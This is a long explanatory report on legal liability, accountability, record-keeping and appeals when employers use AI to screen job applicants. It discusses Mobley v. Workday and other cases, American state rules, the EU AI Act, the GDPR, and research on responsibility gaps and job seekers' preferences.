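The repaired system should go back to silent running and pass all of its original tests again, plus a new one based on the failure. Changing a prompt to fix one error may cause another.

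## Legal responsibility of employers and tool vendors

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, an employer remains liable for discrimination when software made or shaped the decision, whether the employer built the software or bought it. As of December 2026, the tool vendor's legal duties to applicants are less clear, and some of the main laws written for AI have not yet taken effect.

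### Why software doesn't protect the employer

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. An employer commits disparate treatment if it rejects someone because of a protected characteristic such as race or age. Disparate impact occurs, even without such a motive, when a practice that looks neutral excludes one group far more than another and the employer can't justify it. The usual evidence is adverse impact in the selection rates.

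If the disparity is by race or sex, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it is by age, the employer must show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. European and British law allow a similar defence if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If the retailer's system shortlists fewer women, proof that its scores predict how well payroll managers work would support a defence much better than a vendor's general claim of accuracy.

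President Trump signed an order in April 2025 against the use of disparate impact in federal enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, as lawyers point out in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Some states are making the employer's responsibility explicit. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in effect since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. The law may change little in practice, because delegating a decision was already a poor defence under federal law.

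### One applicant and more than 100 rejections

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of whether a tool vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen applications.

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out Mobley's allegations. Mobley has a finance degree and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. From 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. He was also rejected for a job at Hewlett Packard Enterprise whose requirements, he alleges, matched the contract work he was already doing there.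 Some employers also required personality tests, which he says put people with depression or anxiety at a disadvantage.

Mobley's 100 rejections are striking but hard to interpret. If a qualified applicant had a 5% chance of passing each screen and the decisions were unrelated, his chance of failing all 100 would be about 0.6%. With a 2% chance of passing each screen, it would be about 13%. Among millions of applicants, some will have such a record even if no tool is biased. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests software sent it, but a fixed rule chosen by the employer could have triggered it. Mobley didn't have to rule out these explanations at the start, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the claim is plausible.

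### When a vendor acts for the employer

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 because it didn't support the argument that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an employer's agent. Mobley added more detail, and Lin allowed part of the case to continue in July 2024.

The judge rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley hadn't plausibly alleged that Workday did so. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent. The federal laws against discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If an employer hands a traditional function such as rejecting applicants to another company, that company can be liable for how it performs the function, and the employer does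 not escape liability.

Workday had argued that these laws make employers liable for what their agents do but don't make the agents liable. Lin tested this with a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the knowledge of the employers that use it. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed only if the employer knew. Lin reasoned that, without liability for agents, it appeared nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

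She also refused to distinguish software from people. In an earlier case, a benefits administrator used mortality tables that led to higher payments to men. The appeals court considered which function the employer had delegated, not how the administrator carried it out. If software were exempt, a company could avoid the law by selling an automated version of the same calculation.

Under the ruling, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet isn't the employer's agent. Mobley's claim survived because he alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. An LLM that applies preferences the employer never chose looks more like a participant than a spreadsheet does, but the case was not about LLMs.

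Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew or should have known about the effects of its tools, but according to a summary of the ruling by Midpage, a legal research service, awareness of an effect is not enough to prove intent. Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability to proceed.

### Who may join the age claim

Mobley next asked to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed this on May 16, 2025. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, a person must meet three conditions:

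- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday's software rejected the application automatically.

One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A person with a "low" match could qualify even if a recruiter made the final decision. Lin left it to the parties to discuss which other results count as recommendations.

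Workday objected that it makes no recommendations, that each customer uses the software differently, and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin replied that the central question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, is the same for every applicant. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period, so notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

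The standard at this stage was low, and the order's only direct effect was to allow applicants to be told about the case and join it. In July 2025, Lin extended the group to people assessed by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. That December, she approved the plan for notifying applicants, according to the Clearinghouse's history. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

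### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026, Judge Lin decided that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Workday had argued that Congress tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants. Lin was unconvinced because the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments, HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country had reached the opposite conclusion, in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), so the age claim could fail on appeal even if the evidence supports it. Lin refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal because an appeal would not advance the litigation, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

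In May, another judge let Workday withhold data from its own bias tests under attorney-client privilege, partly because its lawyers had curated the data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). A company can therefore cite its testing in public and still keep the results from the people suing it. An employer should ask for a vendor's test results before buying and make access to later results part of the contract.

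On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims that the plaintiffs, by then four people, had added under California's employment discrimination law. Not all of them live in the state, but Lin allowed the claims because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law Workday is directly responsible for its own conduct as an agent, so its liability doesn't depend on whether a particular customer is liable.

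She also let a plaintiff who has asthma and survived cancer pursue a disability claim. The plaintiff alleges that screening tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and mark applicants down for them. Paired tests with employment gaps can reveal the same proxy problem.

Workday won on two points. Lin struck out an Asian American plaintiff's new claim of discrimination, and a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. Both went beyond the changes she had permitted to the complaint. Her decision did not affect Mobley's original race claim.

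### Workday's reply that customers decide

Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive in June that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes", and that the technology considers only job qualifications.

Workday developed this argument in two filings on November 10, 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants defined by race, sex, age and disability. The other asks Lin to break up the group of 15,000. Workday argues that customers choose which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the people who joined. It says the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly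 500 that did not.

That comparison weakens the individual stories as evidence, because most applications fail with or without AI, but it doesn't show that the tools are fair. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers that used the features and at those that didn't. Workday says the data exchanged in the case contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. In 2025, Lin had suggested that graduation years could help identify older applicants.

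Workday's description of its customers as the ones who decide is fair if a recruiter reads every application and gives a "low" match little weight, but not if she opens only the highest-ranked files. Employers may use the scores in both ways, which helps Workday argue that a court would have to examine each job separately.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated. Courts have so far ruled on which claims may continue and who may join them. Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for March 9, 2027. Infobae reports that if she breaks up the age group, Workday wants the members' claims dismissed in a way that still lets them sue individually.

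### A birth-date filter and a secret score

Few similar lawsuits have been filed, possibly because many applicants don't know that employers use AI, according to a Reuters report translated in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Two other American cases rest on different kinds of evidence and law.

In 2022, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors to teach English online to students in China. It alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, turning away more than 200 qualified Americans. One applicant noticed after she submitted two applications, identical except for the date of birth, and got an interview only for the second, which had the more recent date. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

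The alleged filter was a simple rule that the employer itself had set, and it required no modern AI. The settlement therefore has little bearing on vendors' liability or on models that learn hidden preferences. It does show that a single pair of applications can be enough to expose a fixed rule.

In January 2026, two job applicants in California sued Eightfold, which sells software for matching applicants to jobs, under credit-reporting law. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and gives employers a score predicting each applicant's success, without letting applicants see or correct it. Eightfold disputes their account of how it collects data.

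The applicants suing Eightfold rely partly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that also covers background reports for employment. An employer that uses such a report must tell the applicant, get her written permission, and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The company that compiles the report must investigate errors she disputes. The main legal question is whether an AI match score is this kind of report. Eightfold's strongest argument would be that it only processes an employer's own files. The applicants' case is stronger if Eightfold adds information from elsewhere.

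If the applicants win, Amina could use the law without proving discrimination. She would be entitled to see and dispute a report that wrongly listed her as having no team experience. This would help people a system makes random errors about, who have no claim under discrimination law.

### American state rules

State laws add duties that apply before anyone proves discrimination. Rules from California's Civil Rights Council, which took effect on October 1, 2025, confirm that the state's discrimination law covers automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. Evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, can count for or against an employer. An employer that deletes the system's scores each month would break the retention rule and lose evidence it might need.

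Separate privacy rules in California apply to larger businesses that use technology to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal. From January 1, 2027, these businesses must tell people beforehand and explain the decision process on request. They must also let people opt out, with exceptions that include some systems where people can appeal the decision to a human.

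California's governor vetoed a bill restricting automated discipline and dismissal in October 2025. In 2026, the state adopted a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. Employers should check when the ban starts and what it requires of the person involved, since a weak definition of human decision-making could allow a manager to approve a firing with a single click.

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions, and may not use zip codes as a substitute for a protected characteristic. Unlike New York City, Illinois doesn't require a yearly bias audit.

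Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that imposes duties on both developers and users of systems that influence important decisions. The legislature then postponed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026 while it reconsidered those duties. Employers there need to work from the current statute because older summaries may describe duties or dates that no longer apply.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill in Congress included a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so employers have to comply unless Congress overrides the law or a court blocks it.

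### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies AI systems by risk. Its high-risk category includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, for example by filtering applications or evaluating candidates. It also includes systems that make decisions about promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance.

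A system can be exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts résumés to one file format might qualify for this exception. The exception never applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability. A tool that ranks applicants would therefore rarely qualify.

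The Act gives separate duties to the provider, usually the tool vendor, and the deployer, usually the employer. The provider must manage risks, examine its training data for possible bias, and write technical documentation and instructions. It must design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements.

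The employer must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and tell applicants when a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

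An employer can become a provider without intending to. If it configures a general chatbot that was not sold for recruitment so that it ranks applicants, it changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one and may then have the provider's duties as well as its own. Buying a cheap general model and writing a prompt could therefore create more legal work than buying a specialised product.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for employment systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Discrimination and data protection law still apply during the delay. So does the Act's ban on systems that infer workers' emotions, which has applied since February 2025 with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

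The high-risk employment category concerns people and their work, so it does not cover ordinary supplier selection. A city that uses AI to compare two payroll companies has none of these employment duties, although public procurement rules still apply. The category does cover a system that picks individual freelancers, because it explicitly includes access to self-employment. In the United States, a federal law bans intentional race discrimination in making contracts, so a company that rejects a supplier because of its owner's race can be liable.

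### Decisions without a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already gives European applicants some protection. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introduction lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

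The three exceptions are that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, that a law authorises it, or that the person has given explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Consent is a doubtful basis in hiring, because an applicant who needs the job may feel unable to refuse. On the contract exception, European data protection authorities accepted in guidelines finalised in 2018 that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need to sift out irrelevant ones automatically, but this reasoning is harder to apply to an employer with 200 applications.

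It was long unclear whether Article 22 of the GDPR covered a company that only supplies a score. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under a narrower reading, the agency could say that it made no decision, while the lender might be unable to explain the score.

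The reasoning in SCHUFA could also apply to a vendor whose match scores largely determine who gets an interview, which is close to the question in Mobley's case. But SCHUFA was about credit, and a court would have to examine how heavily the employer relied on the score. It seems fairly clear that the retailer relies on it heavily for the 1,900 applicants whose files its recruiter never opens.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of possible fraud, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the human role was much more than symbolic. Uber therefore owed those drivers information about the reasoning behind the decisions. An employer that claims human review should keep evidence of what the reviewer examined and whether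 she could change the result.

The EU has since adopted a stricter rule for digital labour platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Under Directive 2024/2831, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put this into national law, so a worker's rights depend on what their country has enacted. The directive doesn't cover an ordinary retailer that uses software to rate its staff.

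By contrast, the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction in Article 22 with rules that allow more decisions, including hiring decisions, to be fully automated. These rules have applied since February 2026. The employer must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. A decision counts as fully automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so an employer can't avoid these duties by having someone give token approval.

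### Who owes what to whom

The table lists the main duties as of December 2026. An employer that recruits in several places may owe more than one set.

| Who | What they owe | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in the US, EU and UK | Decisions free of unlawful discrimination, with or without software | Applicants and employees | Already in force |
| US tool vendors that act as employers' agents | The same, for the functions they perform | Applicants | Existing law, as read in the *Mobley* rulings; no final judgment |
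| US employers that use background reports | Notice, a request for permission, and a copy before rejection | Applicants | Already in force; the Eightfold suit tests whether AI scores count |
| California employers | Four years of records from automated systems | Applicants and employees, who may need them as evidence | October 1, 2025 |
| Larger California businesses | Notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out with exceptions | Applicants and employees | January 1, 2027 |
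| Illinois employers | Notice of AI use, and no discriminatory effects from it | Applicants and employees | January 1, 2026 |
| Providers of high-risk systems in the EU | Risk management, documentation, instructions and a design that allows oversight | Employers that use the system, and regulators | December 2, 2027 |
| Employers that use high-risk systems in the EU | Competent oversight, monitoring, logs and notice | Applicants, workers and their representatives | December 2, 2027 |
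| Organisations under the GDPR | No fully automated significant decisions outside the exceptions, and safeguards within them | Applicants and employees | May 25, 2018 |
| Labour platforms in the EU | A human decision before suspending or removing someone | Platform workers | National laws due by December 2, 2026 |
| UK employers that fully automate significant decisions | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | Applicants and employees | February 2026 |

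## Naming responsible people, giving reasons and hearing appeals

Before an organisation starts using an AI system, it has to decide who is responsible for preventing wrongful rejections and who will reopen an applicant's file if one occurs. A court can make the employer pay for a wrongful rejection without deciding either question.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can do harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. In his view, people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what to expect, so she is responsible for how she uses it and the manufacturer is responsible for defects. He contrasts this with an imagined office lift that adapts to traffic in the building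 and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since installation, so the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, and nobody in the building chose it.

Most LLMs used in hiring don't keep learning from each employer's cases, but they can create a similar problem. Suppose the retailer's system overlooks Amina's experience managing six people because her résumé lists it in a table. Nobody intended or foresaw that error, and the software can't be held responsible for it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) points out that punishing an AI system would be meaningless because it can't suffer or carry guilt.

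*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that whoever activates an autonomous system chooses to do so and can foresee that it might make errors. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) similarly argues that others can judge whether a doctor's reliance on an AI was reasonable, even if the doctor did not know how it would perform for a particular patient.

Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without proper warnings, but treats this as a different question. It is the more useful question for an employer, because a manager who lets a system reject 45,000 people a year can't predict each error but can estimate how many there will be. If she skipped the tests, she is to blame for the errors they would have revealed. If she tested the system properly, kept checking it and found that it made fewer serious errors than recruiters did, a remaining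 error may be nobody's fault, like a patient's unforeseeable allergic reaction to a drug. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also conclude that there is no responsibility gap. They argue that either nobody is to blame for the harm, or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame.

Amina has lost an interview in either case. Matthias mostly discusses moral blame and legal liability together, but an employer can separate blame from the duty to put things right. It can owe Amina a correction even if nobody did anything wrong, so it needs to give someone the job of making corrections.

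### Why blame falls on the nearest person

When an automated system fails, people often blame someone, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with a clogged filter. News reports focused on human error. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was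 driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern in how the public assigns blame, so they don't show how common that pattern is. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Investigators had spent months on the case before it became public, and the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. An employer can learn from this case by saving its AI system's logs and investigating before naming anyone.

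Like the safety driver, a recruiter who has 14 seconds for each application is named as responsible for decisions she can't check. Matthias's view that control requires knowledge and choice suggests a working rule that an organisation should hold someone responsible for a system's errors only if she has the authority to stop it, access to its records and enough time to use them.

### Five responsibilities at one retailer

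The retailer could divide the work as follows. Each responsibility has one named person, because committee members can easily disown a shared fault.

| Responsibility | Who has it | What that person can do | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Head of payroll | Approve or change the requirements and weights | Requirements the job doesn't need |
| Testing | An analyst outside the recruitment team | Block a launch or a new version | Faults the agreed tests should have found |
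| Exceptions | HR director | Waive a requirement in writing | Waivers granted and refused |
| Individual decisions | The recruiter for the vacancy | Open any file, overrule any result and halt rejections for her vacancy | The cases she had time to examine |
| Monitoring | HR risk manager | Read all logs and pause automatic rejections | Problems the regular checks should have revealed |

The senior manager who approved automatic rejections is accountable for that decision, for giving these five people enough time, and for any problem that none of them covers.

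Suppose the retailer discovers that its system has been ignoring tables in résumés for three months. The head of payroll is not at fault, because asking for experience of leading a team was reasonable, but would be if the criteria had wrongly demanded retail experience. The analyst is at fault if she never tested a résumé with a table, unless the vendor introduced the error later in an unannounced update. The risk manager is at fault if the monthly samples contained several such errors and he did nothing. The recruiter isn't to blame for rejections she never saw.

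The retailer should check that each person has enough time for the task. Reading a monthly sample of 300 files at four minutes each takes 20 hours. If the risk manager has two hours a week for this, he can read about 130, and the senior manager is responsible for the other 170 going unread.

### What the contract with the vendor should include

These people can do their jobs only if the vendor gives them the information and access they need. The last column lists invented examples of contract terms that an employer should try to change before signing.

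| What the employer needs | Why | A term that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for comparable jobs | The analyst can compare them with the employer's own vacancies | "Validated across industries" |
| Notice of model changes | She can repeat the tests before the new version makes decisions | "We may improve the service at any time" |
| Logs of inputs, versions and outputs | The risk manager can find everyone a fault affected | "Summary reports on request" |
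| Permission to test | The analyst can submit paired and invented applications | A ban on fictitious applicants |
| Terms on liability | The vendor pays for the faults it causes | A limit of one month's fees |

Notice is most useful if the employer can stay on the old version until it has finished testing the new one. Many vendors build on another company's model, so the contract should also name that model and require the vendor to pass on any notice it receives.

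The employer should compare the limit on liability with the likely cost of a failure. Rereading three months of applications cost $75,000 in the earlier example, so a limit of $40,000 would leave the retailer paying nearly half, before any compensation to applicants.

### What vendors disclose when buyers ask

A buyer that relies on a vendor's own description will probably learn what the tool is for but not how well it works. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors answer 23 open questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, created it for public purchasing. The researchers scored 39 completed forms and interviewed ten people from public agencies and nine from vendors, two of whom worked on tools for evaluating proposals.

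Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score for explaining the tool's intended use and limits, and 22 got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. One vendor that did give a figure claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which means little unless the buyer knows what the test contained.

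Some vendors used the form to advertise. Others worried that competitors could obtain their answers through public records requests. Vendors that built on models such as GPT-4 often didn't have the information themselves. A vague form is therefore weak evidence that a product is bad. These vendors had chosen to take part in a transparency scheme, so vendors outside it may disclose even less.

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation, alongside independent audits, trial projects and other governments' experience. An official who reads "90% accuracy" can ask how many cases the vendor tested, who decided which answers were right and how well people did on the same cases. If the vendor says that mandatory human review addresses bias, the official can ask what the reviewers see and how often they change a result. A private employer may get fuller answers by offering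 confidentiality, because public records laws generally don't apply to it.

### The record of one rejection

Good answers from the vendor help before the purchase, but to explain or correct a particular decision, the retailer needs a record made at the time of the decision, because a newer version of the model may give a different result. Amina's record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Amina's entry |
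|---|---|
| Evidence | Her résumé exactly as she sent it, and the text the software extracted |
| Criteria | Payroll knowledge 50%, leading a team 30%, payroll software 20%, each graded from 0 to 3 |
| System | Versions of the model and prompt, and a cut-off of 2.0 |
| Grades | 3 for payroll knowledge and 2 for software, each with the supporting passage; 0 for leading a team, with no passage found |
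| Result | 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.9, so the system rejected her |
| Human involvement | Nobody opened the file |
| Exceptions | None requested |
| Afterwards | The reasons sent to her, any appeal and its result |

Keeping both the original résumé and the extracted text lets a reviewer discover the missing table. The record contains personal information, so the retailer should limit who can read it and set a lawful date for deleting it.

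### Reasons the retailer can honestly give

The retailer could ask the LLM to write Amina a paragraph explaining her rejection. It would probably be fluent, but it might not describe what produced the result. If the model gives the score first, the explanation can't have influenced it. If the model writes the reasons first, they can influence the score, but so can details they leave out, such as the applicant's name. In tests described earlier, models sometimes gave reasons that were untrue or contradicted their own decisions.

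The retailer can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. For example, it can add a plain sentence saying that Amina managed six people, then repeat the grading several times. If her grade for leading a team stays at 0, the lack of such a sentence wasn't the reason for it. If the grade rises, the stated reason has some support, although other details may also have mattered.

The retailer can more safely base its explanation on the parts of the process it controls. It can truthfully tell Amina that software rejected her application without a person reading it, that she scored 1.9 and needed 2.0, and that the system found no evidence of leading a team. It can add that a grade of 1 on that criterion would have raised her total to 2.2, which would have been enough. She would then know what to challenge, though not why the model gave her that grade.

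If the retailer had asked the LLM for a single overall score, it could honestly tell her only that she scored 54, that the cut-off was 60, and that it doesn't know which parts of her application kept her below it. An employer that would be embarrassed to send that message shouldn't let the system reject people based on such a score. Some laws also give applicants a right to an explanation.

Detailed reasons may encourage the next applicant to claim that she led a team too. Her claim is useful evidence if it is true, and the retailer can call her former employer to check. The retailer can disclose its criteria while keeping the prompt secret.

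### An appeal that can change the result

Amina replies that she managed six people and points to the table. Her appeal should go to someone who had no part in the original decision. That reviewer reads the original résumé before looking at the system's grades, and can phone the hospital if the claim needs checking. The reviewer gives Amina a 2 for leading a team, which raises her total to 2.5, and adds her to the interview list.

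The reviewer needs the power to do this herself. If she can only recommend that the recruitment team reconsider, the people who made the mistake decide whether to correct it. An appeal is also of little use once someone else has the job, so the retailer could allow a week for appeals and make no offer until it has dealt with them. If 2% of the 1,940 applicants it didn't shortlist appealed, and each appeal took 15 minutes, the work would take about ten hours.

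The retailer then has to look for other people with the same problem. Suppose 140 rejected applicants also used tables and got a 0 for leading a team. Rereading their files at four minutes each takes a little over nine hours. Most of them will not have appealed, perhaps because they assumed the rejection was correct. A small number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system makes few errors.

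When an employee appeals a promotion decision, the reviewer shouldn't report to the manager who turned the employee down. If a losing bidder shows that the city's AI system misread tables in the bid, the city should check every bid for the same fault, since correcting only one would treat bidders unequally.

### Whether job seekers want more than fewer errors

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether applicants think a sufficiently accurate hiring system can do without appeals. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a person, a human evaluation from the start,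 or an independent bias audit.

The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that a job seeker would choose a system.

| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
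| Appeal to a person | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

The effect of appeals on people's choices barely changed when the system made more errors, staying within a margin of 3 percentage points. If people valued appeals only for correcting errors, the effect should have grown. A perfect appeal process has three times as many mistakes to fix when a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as when it rejects 10%. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value a fair procedure partly for its own sake, for example because it treats them with respect.

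Other explanations are possible. Participants didn't learn how well the appeals worked, so they may have doubted that a system that made many errors would have a good appeal process. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The choices were hypothetical, and the features required no time or effort. The result still counts against the employer's argument, because people preferred a system with an appeal even at the lowest error rate.

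Applicants' approval doesn't show that a procedure works. Participants preferred, by just 3 points, a human who decided on every application to one who saw only the applications the AI had passed, even though only the first could rescue someone the AI would have rejected. An employer could therefore win applicants' approval with an appeals process that never changes a decision. The retailer can check its own appeals process by planting known errors among the appeals, as in ordinary reviews.
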